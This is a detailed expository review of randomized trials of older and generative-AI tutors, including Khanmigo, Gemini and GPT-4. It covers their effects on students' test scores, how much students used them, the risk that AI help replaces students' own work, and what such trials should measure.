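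The researchers first model how much students with the tutor use it, based on characteristics known before the trial, such as earlier scores, grade and school. They use this model to give each comparison student a range of plausible values for how much that student would have used the tutor. They then compare the scores of students who have the tutor with those of comparison students whose predicted use is similar. They repeat the comparison across the range of predictions, so that uncertainty about use widens the final interval. In practice, a computer makes all these estimates together.

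Sales and Pane, in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms in a Randomized Effectiveness Trial of the Cognitive Tutor*, applied this method to the second-year high school results. They split students at the median for time and sections, and into thirds for help, which they measured as hints and errors per problem:

| Use if assigned to the tutor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (median about 22 hours) | 0.12 SD | – | 0.32 SD |
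| Sections (median 27) | −0.02 SD | – | 0.30 SD |
| Help needed | 0.30 SD | 0.12 SD | −0.08 SD |

The result for time is inconclusive, because the interval for the difference is −0.32 to 0.74 SD. The difference for sections is clearer, at 0.32 SD (0.14 to 0.49). Students who covered more sections may have gained more because the final test covered many topics. But they may also have been quicker learners, or their schools may have given the software more time, so the result doesn't show that a teacher could raise scores by rushing a class through more sections.

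The findings on help depend heavily on how researchers measure it. According to *Mastery Learning in Practice*, a 2016 analysis of the same trial found smaller effects for students with very high or very low levels of help than for those in between. Hints and errors partly reflect how hard a student finds algebra, so *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* counted only problems on which the student made an error or asked for a hint. Students more inclined to ask for hints on these problems seemed to benefit slightly more from the course, but the estimated probability that this pattern was real was only 75%.

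The same article also reports a matched comparison within the tutor group, in which frequent hint users scored between 0.12 and 0.18 SD lower than similar students who asked for hints less often. Both findings could be true if hints reduce learning but the students who rely on them benefit more from other parts of the course. The matching may also have missed a difference in ability, since an unmeasured factor as important as the pretest could explain the lower scores.

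Sales and Pane estimated that the effect was 0.08 SD smaller for a student at the 75th percentile in the tendency to master sections than for one at the 25th, contrary to what the software's designers would have expected. The interval, from −0.21 to 0.05, includes no difference. There was no sign that the course failed to help students whom the software moved on without mastery. These students also had lower pretest scores on average, so the course may simply have helped weaker students more.

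Principal stratification avoids the assumption that heavy and light users are otherwise alike, but it relies on a model that researchers can't fully check, because they never see how comparison students would have used the tutor. Sales and Pane first tried the share of sections each student mastered as their measure. The model's predicted shares for the comparison group looked clearly different from the actual shares in the tutor group, although random assignment should have made them similar. Sales and Pane then switched to a measure that accounts for how many sections a student tried and how hard those sections were.

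### Getting classes to use the software

Randomising something that increases use is the most direct way to find out whether more use causes more learning. In *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively*, Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments in which weekly coaching helped elementary and middle school mathematics teachers get students practising regularly on Khan Academy. The coaching raised mathematics scores by 0.12 to 0.22 SD, counting all students in the assigned classes.

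The gains came mostly from classes that averaged at least 35 minutes of practice a week. Teachers who reached that level tended to believe in the program from the start, have a clear plan for when students would practise, and follow up with those who struggled. Protecting time in the timetable very likely increases use, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the coaching. The researchers did not randomise protected time, and enthusiastic teachers may both protect the time and teach better.

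A trial of coaching can also give a rough estimate of the effect of extra practice. Suppose coaching raises weekly use from 15 to 35 minutes and scores by 0.10 SD. Dividing the gain by the 20 extra minutes gives 0.05 SD for every ten extra minutes a week. Like the treatment-on-the-treated formula, this calculation assumes that coaching raises scores only by increasing practice. If coaches also help teachers notice who is struggling, extra practice doesn't account for the whole gain. To separate the effect of practice from the coach's other effects, researchers could randomly assign some classes a fixed practice period without a coach.

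### What an AI tutor trial should log

In the 18 schools with the best records, 164 students in RAND's trial did not appear in the logs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these students had never used the software or their records were missing. The recorded times also had errors. Three students had negative totals, and the researchers left out 91 with more than 110 hours when they compared hours across states. A new trial can avoid many of these problems by starting with a list of every assigned student, recording zero for those who never log in, and excluding idle time.

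Hours of use are even less informative for a generative AI tutor. In the same 20 minutes, one student may explain a proof while another copies answers. Researchers should therefore record whether the student tried a problem before asking for help and whether the tutor gave away the answer. In *Problem-Solving Behavior and EdTech Effectiveness*, Sales, Vanacore and colleagues use the time, errors and hints on each problem to identify different ways of working. They then estimate whether the software's effect differs between students who tend to work in these different ways. Researchers could probably do something similar with conversations, provided they decide how to classify the conversations before seeing the test scores.

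Researchers also need records of AI use in the comparison group. RAND could assume that these students hardly used Cognitive Tutor, but students in a trial of an AI tutor may have a chatbot on their phones, so U(0), a student's use if assigned to the comparison group, may not be zero. If researchers divide AI use into heavy and light, they have four possible strata instead of two, and they can never observe the same student's use under both assignments. Schools can't log chatbot use on private phones, so short surveys during the year are probably the best available source.

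| What to record | What it helps researchers find out |
|---|---|
| Every assigned student, including non-users | Whether a missing log means no use |
| Active time, with dates | How much students used the tutor, and when |
| Attempts, errors and help on each problem | Whether students did the work themselves |
| Topics that teachers skipped or reordered | Whether the class followed the intended course |
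| Timetabled sessions and teacher coaching | What support the result depends on |
| The model version and its instructions | Which product students were using |
| AI use in the comparison group | What the tutor was competing with |

Full conversations may contain private details unrelated to mathematics. Researchers studying how children use a tutor often won't need to keep the text. They can classify each exchange (for instance, by whether the tutor gave the answer), check a sample by hand, and store only the classifications with the test scores.

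## What school trials of generative AI tutors have found

In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated the review that had found only 20 strong causal studies of AI in education. It now includes 52, of which 42 tested tools for students. Five of the new student studies involved US schoolchildren, compared with none before, but most of the new research still took place in higher education.

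Only two of the five studies assigned students at random. One compared an interactive AI textbook with an ordinary digital one among 58 high school students and followed them for a week at most. The other tested an AI tutor inside mathematics practice software with 6,997 students in 20 schools. Two others compared sixth graders who used an AI reading and writing tool with sixth graders who had standard lessons, and the fifth analysed how students' work on a mathematics platform changed after ChatGPT's release.

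The update covers papers up to June 2026, so it predates the study that most resembles the large trials of the older tutors. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on two years of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023 after getting early access to GPT-4.

### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools

Hamilton County, Tennessee, gives students who are behind in mathematics a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. The district selects them mainly by their scores on MAP, a standardised test that all students take three times a year. In each of 18 middle schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in these sessions, while the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. In total, 28 grades used the tutor and 25 did not. The analysis included almost 2,500 students.

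Khan Academy used each student's MAP score to choose exercises at a suitable level. Students could open Khanmigo, a chat window, from any exercise. Khan Academy worried that an unrestricted chatbot would do students' work for them, so it set up Khanmigo to reply with hints and questions instead of answers. Students could type whatever they liked or click a ready-made request, such as one for help checking an answer.

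The comparison students also used software in 14 of the 18 schools. In ten of these they combined practice programs with other teaching, and in four they used only the programs. The programs, such as IXL and Zearn, had no conversational AI. The trial therefore measured the advantage of Khan Academy with Khanmigo over ordinary remedial teaching in 2024–26. A district would want to know this, but the comparison is likely to show a smaller advantage than one with classes that used no software.

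Students left the remedial sessions once their scores had improved enough, and by the last term 40% of the sample had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept these students in the analysis. If the program works, more of its best learners leave, so comparing only the students who remain would be biased against the program. In this trial, such a comparison would have increased the tutor group's disadvantage at the start of a term from 0.04 to 0.09 SD.

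The researchers excluded one school where staff had broken the random assignment. A teacher there thought the software worked efficiently and enrolled extra students in the grade that had it. When Oreopoulos and Low used a statistical model to reconstruct the school's original groups and added the school back, the average effect per term hardly changed (0.043 instead of 0.040 SD).

### A small gain, mostly in the second year

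Students assigned to Khanmigo practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, and the comparison students for almost none. Over a school year, the effects on MAP mathematics scores were small:

| | Effect of assignment | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.02 SD | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Second year | 0.08 SD | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| Both years together | 0.06 SD | −0.01 to 0.13 |

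The second-year interval only just excludes zero, and the combined one includes it, so the figure of 0.06 SD is strictly a null result. The evidence is slightly stronger for single terms, which the researchers had chosen as their main measure. In an average term, students with Khanmigo gained 1.3 national percentile ranks more than the others (p = .04). A method better suited to a modest number of clusters gives a p-value of .051.

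The improvement between the years could easily be chance (p = .61), although students also practised more in the second year. The trial was too small to settle such questions. The standard error for both years together was 0.035 SD, so the minimum detectable effect for a school year was about 0.10 SD.

The paper's highest headline figure, 0.14 SD, is a treatment-on-the-treated effect for the second year. Students assigned to Khanmigo spent an average of 61% of their terms that year in remedial sessions, so dividing the effect of assignment, 0.084 SD, by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. The division also widens the interval, to roughly 0.00 to 0.28 SD. The 0.14 SD estimate is too high if students kept any benefit after leaving the sessions, because the calculation assumes they kept none.

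In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, says he wants to "anchor on" 0.14 SD. He misreads this as the result for students who stayed in the remedial programme for the whole second year, but the researchers deliberately avoided comparing only those students. He also suggests that the effect might have been even larger if the most successful students had not left, but students with Khanmigo were not detectably more likely to leave than the others. He is right that the comparison students' own software made the trial a harder test to pass.

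### Did the AI contribute anything?

The trial tested Khan Academy and Khanmigo together, so it can't separate their effects directly. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test scores can be explained without the AI tutor. They base this mainly on research by Taryn Eames and colleagues, who used the same MAP test to estimate how much students learn from Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Each hour of practice over a year raised scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently.

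In the second year of the Tennessee trial, students assigned to Khanmigo practised for an average of 10.8 hours. At 0.0047 to 0.0086 SD per hour, that much practice without any AI would be expected to raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The actual effect was 0.08 SD, which is within this range.

This means the AI need not have contributed much, though it may have. The trial's own estimate for an hour of practice that year is 0.0079 SD, with an interval from almost zero to about 0.016. The upper end is more than three times the benchmark average without AI. That benchmark also comes from other classrooms, and its researchers did not randomise how much students practised.

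Oreopoulos and Low also found that, within the Khanmigo group, students who mastered more skills per week had higher scores at the end of the term. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo also scored slightly higher, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared students who had mastered the same number of skills. This is only weak evidence that chatting doesn't help. If Khanmigo helps students at all, it presumably does so by helping them master skills, and comparing students with equal mastery would hide that benefit.

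A better test gives every student the same practice software and randomly assigns only the AI tutor. Walker and colleagues summarise the trial with 6,997 students, which did this. The AI tutor offered hints and explanations, but students who had it worked more slowly, answered fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. The researchers also randomly chose some students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among these students, the AI tutor improved results on one question of a kind they had practised, but not on the broader measure of learning.

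### Why students hardly used the tutor

The simplest explanation for a small AI effect in Tennessee is that students rarely messaged the AI. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercise records for 563 students in the second year. 96% of them sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student sent one on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

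The messages they did send were mostly short:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on ready-made requests | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies, such as "idk", and requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-topic messages | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible, but Khanmigo's questions often called for that kind of reply. In one of the off-topic messages, a student requested an essay on the history of pizza.

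On 29 January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat open by default soon after an exercise page loaded. There was no detectable change in the share of exercise sessions in which students wrote a message, either overall or after mistakes, or in the number of messages per conversation. This suggests that the extra click needed to open the chat was not what had kept students from writing.

The click was probably never the main obstacle. Students still had to decide that they wanted help and put their confusion into words, which Khan Academy's leaders had found many students struggled to do. Many may have just wanted to get on to the next question. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use Khanmigo as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

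The evidence on the new default compares months before and after the change, so other differences between winter and spring could have hidden a small effect. Still, it fits badly with Oreopoulos and Low's suggestion that better defaults would get students to engage more. Khan Academy has since gone further and made Khanmigo part of the practice itself, but it introduced this version after the trial ended.

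In *AI Tutoring After Mistakes*, Oreopoulos (2026) has registered a year-long trial of a different AI tutor in the same district. Students will be able to use AI help only after they make a mistake. The researchers will look at students' MAP scores and test what they remember, without AI, three to five school weeks after practice.

### State tests and harms in the Khanmigo trial

Oreopoulos and Low also registered Tennessee's annual state mathematics test as a main outcome, but the August 2026 version of their paper doesn't yet include those results. Khan Academy chose exercises based on students' MAP scores in the four areas of mathematics that MAP covers, so the Khanmigo students may have had practice that matched MAP unusually well. The state test has no such link to the software, so a similar gain on it would make the MAP result more convincing.

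The researchers registered no harm outcome. The trial's original entry, AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), lists mathematics and English scores as main outcomes and mentions that the researchers hoped to survey students' attitudes to these subjects, to school and to life in general. The later analysis plan covers only mathematics scores and how students used the software, and the paper reports no attitude survey. So the two-year trial can't show whether Khanmigo made struggling students more confident in mathematics or discouraged them.

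That plan's timing is also a weakness. Oreopoulos and Low (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*) set it out on 13 May 2026, when they already had scores from four of the five terms. They had registered the trial two years earlier, and report that they decided which schools to exclude before analysing outcomes.

### An AI reading platform with human helpers

Use was even lower in two trials of an AI reading platform for younger children. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) gave all the children access to the platform and randomly assigned some of them a human helper as well. The trials therefore tested the effect of adding a helper and can't show whether the platform itself improved children's reading.

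The first trial had 174 children in grades 1 to 5 at after-school programmes, where staff acted as helpers. The second had 181 children in grades 1 to 3 at two schools, where middle school students helped. The helpers asked the children how they were doing, dealt with technical problems and kept small groups on task, but did not teach reading. The children were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week.

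Among the children without a helper, only 61% in the first trial and 53% in the second ever used the platform. Average use, counting children who never logged in, was about two minutes a week in the first trial and five in the second. The platform's provider considers 30 minutes a week the minimum for most children to benefit. The children who used it tended to be stronger students already.

Helpers increased use by about one minute a week in the first trial and 4.4 minutes in the second, although the first increase was not significant at the 5% level. Children with helpers also read 71% more stories in the first trial and 80% more in the second, but these increases were small in absolute terms. In the first trial, the increase amounted to one extra story every five weeks.

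Reading scores did not improve. The estimated effects were −0.05 SD in the first trial and −0.13 SD in the second, and neither was significant. Over the whole period, the helpers added only about 22 minutes of practice per child in the first trial and 98 minutes in the second, so a measurable gain would have been surprising. The intervals also include both a moderate gain and a substantial loss, running from about −0.41 to 0.15 SD in the second trial.

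Sessions with helpers set aside about 15 minutes for the platform, compared with 30 minutes for children working alone. The children with helpers still used it more, which suggests that scheduling time did very little by itself to get children to use it. A school that buys such a platform probably needs an adult to check that the children have logged in.

### Gemini in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

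Google's trial in Sierra Leone found a much larger gain with a different approach, in which the teacher planned the conversation with the AI as part of the lesson. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 12 junior secondary schools. The researchers randomised the 48 mathematics classes within each school and grade. Half were assigned to use Guided Learning, the Gemini mode that walks students through a lesson, in two of their four weekly periods. The other classes kept their normal lessons, so both groups had the same amount of mathematics.

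The teacher first introduced the topic. Students then worked with Gemini in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, with one typing and the other taking notes. Afterwards the class discussed what it had learned. Teachers wrote the opening prompts in advance so that students didn't have to start with a blank chat window. Teachers in both groups received five to six hours of training, because it took place before the random assignment.

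After about eight weeks of lessons, the Gemini classes were 0.26 SD ahead (95% interval: 0.03 to 0.49). Oxford MeasurEd, an outside company, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The main analysis covers the 1,423 students who took both the first and last tests. Another 124 took only the first, but the loss of students was unrelated to whether they had Gemini, according to the AEA RCT Registry.

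The result is encouraging but imprecise. The standard error was about 0.12 SD, so the trial's minimum detectable effect was 0.33 SD. Like RAND's second-year gain in algebra, the estimate may well be too high.

Google and Fab AI also express the gain as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning, based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This conversion implies that students there usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year, so even a modest effect can sound large when expressed in years. If the true effect were at the bottom of the interval, it would convert to about two months.

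A second figure, 0.38 SD for students who completed at least 12 hours, is probably too high as well. About 69% of students reached 12 hours, and 0.258 ÷ 0.69 is 0.37, so 0.38 would be right only if students with fewer hours gained almost nothing.

Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, mostly about mathematics, and 97% were on topic. Only 5% of messages came from conversations in which students mainly wanted answers. Another Gemini model did this sorting using different categories from those used in Tennessee, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the Tennessee ones. The planned lessons and a partner at the same screen probably helped students stay on topic.

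The trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini, because the Gemini classes also got tablets or computers, pair work and structured lessons. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the devices and helped with technical problems, and a school that adopted Gemini on its own might not have one. Google and Fab AI acknowledge that they tested this whole package. A third group with the same lessons and devices, but an ordinary digital textbook instead of Gemini, would have shown what the AI added.

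Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional standard deviation in starting scores. If a student with average starting scores gained 0.26 SD, one who started a standard deviation higher would have gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started a standard deviation lower would have gained about 0.06 SD.

### How the results compare with those of the older tutors

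The AI trials resemble the better trials of older software in their design. Chance decided which grades or classes got the product, and the developers did not write the final tests:

| Trial | Assigned by chance | Length of use | Effect in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Tutor algebra, US high schools | Schools | One year per student | −0.10 SD, then 0.22 SD |
| ASSISTments, Maine | Schools | One year | 0.18 SD |
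| Mindspark, Rajasthan | Schools | 18 months | 0.22 SD |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Grades | One or two years | 0.02 SD, then 0.08 SD |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Classes | Nine weeks | 0.26 SD |

The AI tutor tested in Tennessee did no better than older software. Oreopoulos and Low put the usual effect of mathematics practice programs at 0.05 to 0.20 SD, and their own results were at or below the low end of that range. This may be partly because many of their comparison students already had such programs, whereas the comparison students in RAND's trial of Cognitive Tutor mostly had a textbook.

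The Sierra Leone result looks better than most results for older tutors, but it comes from a short trial, and short trials of the older software also tended to find larger effects. About half of the test questions covered topics that classes had studied during the trial. This was fair to both groups, since both followed the same curriculum, but it made recent progress easier to detect than it would be on a broad state exam. Mindspark is probably a closer comparison than any US product, because both trials took place in poorer countries where many students had fallen far behind the curriculum. Mindspark raised mathematics scores by 0.15 SD after four to five months in Rajasthan's schools, which is well inside the Gemini trial's interval.

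Maths-Whizz is an adaptive program without a chatbot that chooses lessons to suit each child, much like the older tutors. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) reports an English trial of the program with 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5, who are mostly between six and ten years old. Each of the 63 schools used it in some year groups but not others, and the researchers compared the year groups that used it with the same year groups in schools where they did not.

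Pupils with Maths-Whizz made one month more progress than the others on a standardised test, and those eligible for free school meals made two months more. England's Education Endowment Foundation, which commissioned the trial, usually counts an effect of about 0.05 to 0.09 SD as one month, so the average gain was about as large as Khanmigo's in its second year. But the pupils were supposed to use Maths-Whizz for 45 to 60 minutes a week on top of their normal mathematics lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. In Tennessee, by contrast, students used Khanmigo during remedial sessions that both groups attended.

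Aston and colleagues also asked pupils how they felt about mathematics, and those with Maths-Whizz reported slightly more confidence and enjoyment. The Khanmigo researchers spent two years working in 18 schools, and could have collected the same information about an AI tutor by adding a short questionnaire at the end of each year.

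## Testing whether students learn less when AI helps them

A tutor can raise students' scores during practice but leave them less able to solve problems alone, because its help replaces work they would have learned from. If a trial measured success by correct answers during practice, such a tutor would look effective. The Khanmigo and Gemini trials could have detected the loss because they used separate tests rather than the tutors' own records.

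### Clicking through the hints

Designers of the older software already knew the problem, because students could keep asking for hints until the last one gave the answer. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Ryan Baker and colleagues (2004) called this "gaming the system", a term that also covers trying one answer after another until the software accepts it. They observed students using a tutor in class and compared how the students behaved with how they scored on tests. Students who frequently gamed the system scored substantially lower on the final test than students with similar starting knowledge who never did. Other off-task behaviour, such as chatting, was much less strongly related to poor learning.

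Students choose whether to game the tutor, so the link between gaming and low scores doesn't prove that gaming caused the low scores. Some students may click through the hints because they are completely lost, and they would have done badly anyway.

Some designers added a pause before each new hint to slow students down. In *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2006), Baker's group tested software that, when it detected gaming, showed a displeased cartoon dog and gave the student extra exercises on the skipped material. Students gamed less, and those who received many of the exercises learned more than gaming students usually did.

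Better behaviour did not always lead to more learning. Ido Roll and colleagues (2011) added a program to the geometry tutor that commented on how students used hints. The students asked for help more sensibly, and still did so in the month after the comments stopped, but did not learn more geometry.

A student can ask a chatbot for the answer. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes the common remedy of instructing the model to withhold answers and reply with hints or questions, as Khan Academy did with Khanmigo.

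### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial of this remedy, reported by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, from grades 9 to 11, took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied. Students then practised on problems that teachers had written, and took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, and outside graders marked them.

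The school assigns students to its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three groups. One group practised with the textbook and notes. The second also had a chat window with GPT-4, which had instructions to help with the problem and do as the student asked. The third had the same chat window, but teachers gave GPT-4 the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and it had instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution.

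One problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. In the third group, GPT-4 had instructions to begin by asking a stuck student what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and a warning that some students would take the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

The table shows average scores out of 100. For the two AI groups, these are the comparison group's average plus the estimated effect, and the brackets give the effect in standard deviations:

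| Group | Practice, with any help allowed | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | 42.1 (0.48 SD) | 26.7 (−0.19 SD) |
| GPT-4 with teachers' hints | 64.5 (1.26 SD) | 31.7 (−0.01 SD) |

On the exam, students who had practised with unrestricted GPT-4 did worse than students who had practised with a textbook, and those who had practised with the hints did about the same as the textbook group. If the trial had ended after the practice, both versions of GPT-4 would have looked very successful, and a company could have truthfully advertised that its tutor more than doubled students' scores.

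The widely quoted loss of 17% is the 5.4-point difference divided by the comparison group's average of 32.1. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.35 to −0.04 SD, so the true loss could have been small. The trial had 80% power to detect only losses of about 0.22 SD or more, so the estimate may be somewhat too high. The result for the hints is more precise, with an interval from about −0.11 to 0.08 SD, which makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

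The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the trial in 2025 under a new title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which fits these results better.

### Why the students with unrestricted GPT-4 did worse

Bastani and colleagues think students more likely copied GPT-4's answers without working through them than learned wrong methods from it. The unrestricted version was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. But students who practised on a problem where GPT-4 often reasoned wrongly did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problem.

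The messages fit this explanation, since students with unrestricted GPT-4 most often just asked for the answer. GPT-4's arithmetic errors also lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students following the steps should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Copying from a current, more accurate model would raise practice scores further, so the gap between practice and exam scores could well be wider today.

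Students with unrestricted GPT-4 did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the hints thought they had done significantly better, so a survey at the end of the sessions would not have detected the loss.

The laptops probably didn't cause the loss, because the group given hints also had laptops and did no worse than the comparison group, which had none. It's harder to say which safeguard protected the hints group, because its version of GPT-4 both had the correct solutions and withheld them, and the trial didn't test the two changes separately. The trial also covered only one school, and because the exam came immediately after the practice, it can't show whether the loss would have lasted.

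### Adults who learned more with a chatbot

Several trials with university students have found gains instead. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) studied 211 undergraduates (average age 20) at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, and most of that group used ChatGPT. All the students then took a short test without AI.

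The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). On a second, surprise test a week later, they were 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD). The advantage shrank by almost half in points but by only a quarter in standard deviations, because scores on the second test were less spread out. The later advantage fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .068), so the evidence that it lasted is suggestive at best.

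Cheating may explain part of the first result. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules on the test that followed, though nobody broke them on the second test. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the gain on the first test to between 0.15 and 0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identified them.

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' ChatGPT conversations. Most users mainly asked for explanations, while 9% mainly had ChatGPT write for them. The second group submitted better essays at first, but this advantage had disappeared when they wrote alone a week later. The pattern resembles the Turkish one, but 9% of the users is probably only six or seven students, and they chose to use ChatGPT this way.

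The task probably matters as well as the students' age. In Turkey, the class had already covered the topic, so students had to do most of their remaining learning by solving problems, which GPT-4 could do for them. At Middlebury, the topic was new, and a good explanation could teach students something they couldn't quickly find out another way.

Withholding answers does not always help adults either. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026), Cao and colleagues had students study a chapter on the use of words and pictures in teaching. After each exercise, GPT-5 immediately gave some students the correct answer and an explanation. The others first got encouragement and hints, and saw the answer later. Walker and colleagues report that, among the 199 US college students in this trial, those who received immediate answers did better on the final test.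 The staged hints led students to put in more effort and resubmit their work more often, but these students learned less.

Cao's students saw the answer only after submitting their own, whereas the Turkish students could ask for it before trying anything, so the two results conflict less than they might seem to. An answer shown after an attempt is feedback, and the students who learned LISP with an early tutor also progressed faster when feedback was immediate.

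However, adults may not always need to work alone first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave an AI tutor to some of 334 university students preparing for an exam from a textbook. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students who could use it from the start did better than those who had to read by themselves first.

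Trials with schoolchildren are less favourable to unguided use. In one by Kreijkes and colleagues, summarised by Walker and colleagues, 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England studied two texts by using a GPT-3.5 chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, although students preferred it to taking notes. In another trial, with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain, a chatbot that explained its reasoning step by step led to better performance than one that gave only the solution.

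None of this shows at what age students can safely decide for themselves how to use a chatbot, because no trial has given the same task and the same chatbot to twelve-year-olds and undergraduates. But a school that wants to give twelve-year-olds an AI tutor shouldn't rely on results from Middlebury, where the students had an average SAT score of 1386 and had volunteered for a study on learning.

### A college assistant that few students opened

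The largest reported loss also comes from adults, and it is the hardest to explain. The University of Maryland built an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could draw on each course's materials. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost asked for a trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses.

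In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report that final grades among the 2,379 students were 0.29 SD lower in courses with the AI tutor (p < .10). When they compared only sections of the same course, the difference was 0.37 SD. Students with access also took part much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes.

Yet Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. About 40% of those used it only once. If the whole loss of 0.37 SD came from that 15%, the average user would have lost 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to below the 1st, which is not believable for a tool that many users tried only once.

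Something else must account for most of the difference. Instructors might have taught differently because they had the assistant. They also knew which group they were in and set the final grades themselves. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders landing in one group by chance could have made a large difference.

Even if the loss is real, it is weak evidence about AI that guides students through problems, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode. The others left it on the default setting, which answers questions directly. Final grades are also a poor measure of what students can do alone when they include homework that any chatbot can complete.

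### Study time after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 created a natural experiment on students' use of AI outside trials, where nobody assigns them to use it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which the student has to solve by moving objects on the screen. If students were using AI to skip the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after the release.

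The researchers estimated this with the equation

average log time = topic + quarter + β × (quarters since ChatGPT's release, for word problems only)

The topic term accounts for some topics taking longer than others, and the quarter term accounts for anything that affected all problems at once, such as a change to the platform. β is then the extra change per quarter for word problems. For high school topics, β was −0.0341, so over eleven quarters the time spent on word problems was multiplied by e^(11 × −0.0341), or 0.69, relative to other problems, a drop of 31%.

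| Level of the topics | Change in time on word problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to 7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

On college placement tests, the time students took on word problems fell only when they were unsupervised. This suggests that they were using AI rather than getting faster at solving the problems themselves.

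Spending less time isn't necessarily harmful, so the researchers also checked whether students could still solve the problems, using 6,698 answers to randomly chosen questions on supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% interval: 2% to 44%). That would lower a student's chance of answering correctly from 60% to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

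As in Turkey, scores rose when students had help and fell when they didn't. A college that looked only at its unsupervised tests would therefore have concluded that students were getting much better at word problems.

Rismanchian and colleagues consider the reversal very hard to explain without AI. That is convincing for the unsupervised tests, but the fall on the supervised ones could have a separate cause. For example, if students' reading had got worse since the pandemic, they would have done worse on supervised word problems, while using AI would have hidden the decline when they were unsupervised. The researchers did not observe who used AI. They also measured the loss only among people taking college placement tests, so for younger students they have evidence of less study time but not of less knowledge. Rismanchian told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the same thing might be happening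 in writing and science, which the study did not cover.

### Designing a test that can detect the loss

A trial of an AI tutor needs a supervised test that students take without help. If nobody supervises the test, it may measure access to a chatbot, as the ALEKS data suggest. Researchers should also keep the practice scores, because a large gain in practice with no gain on the test is a sign that students let the tutor do the work.

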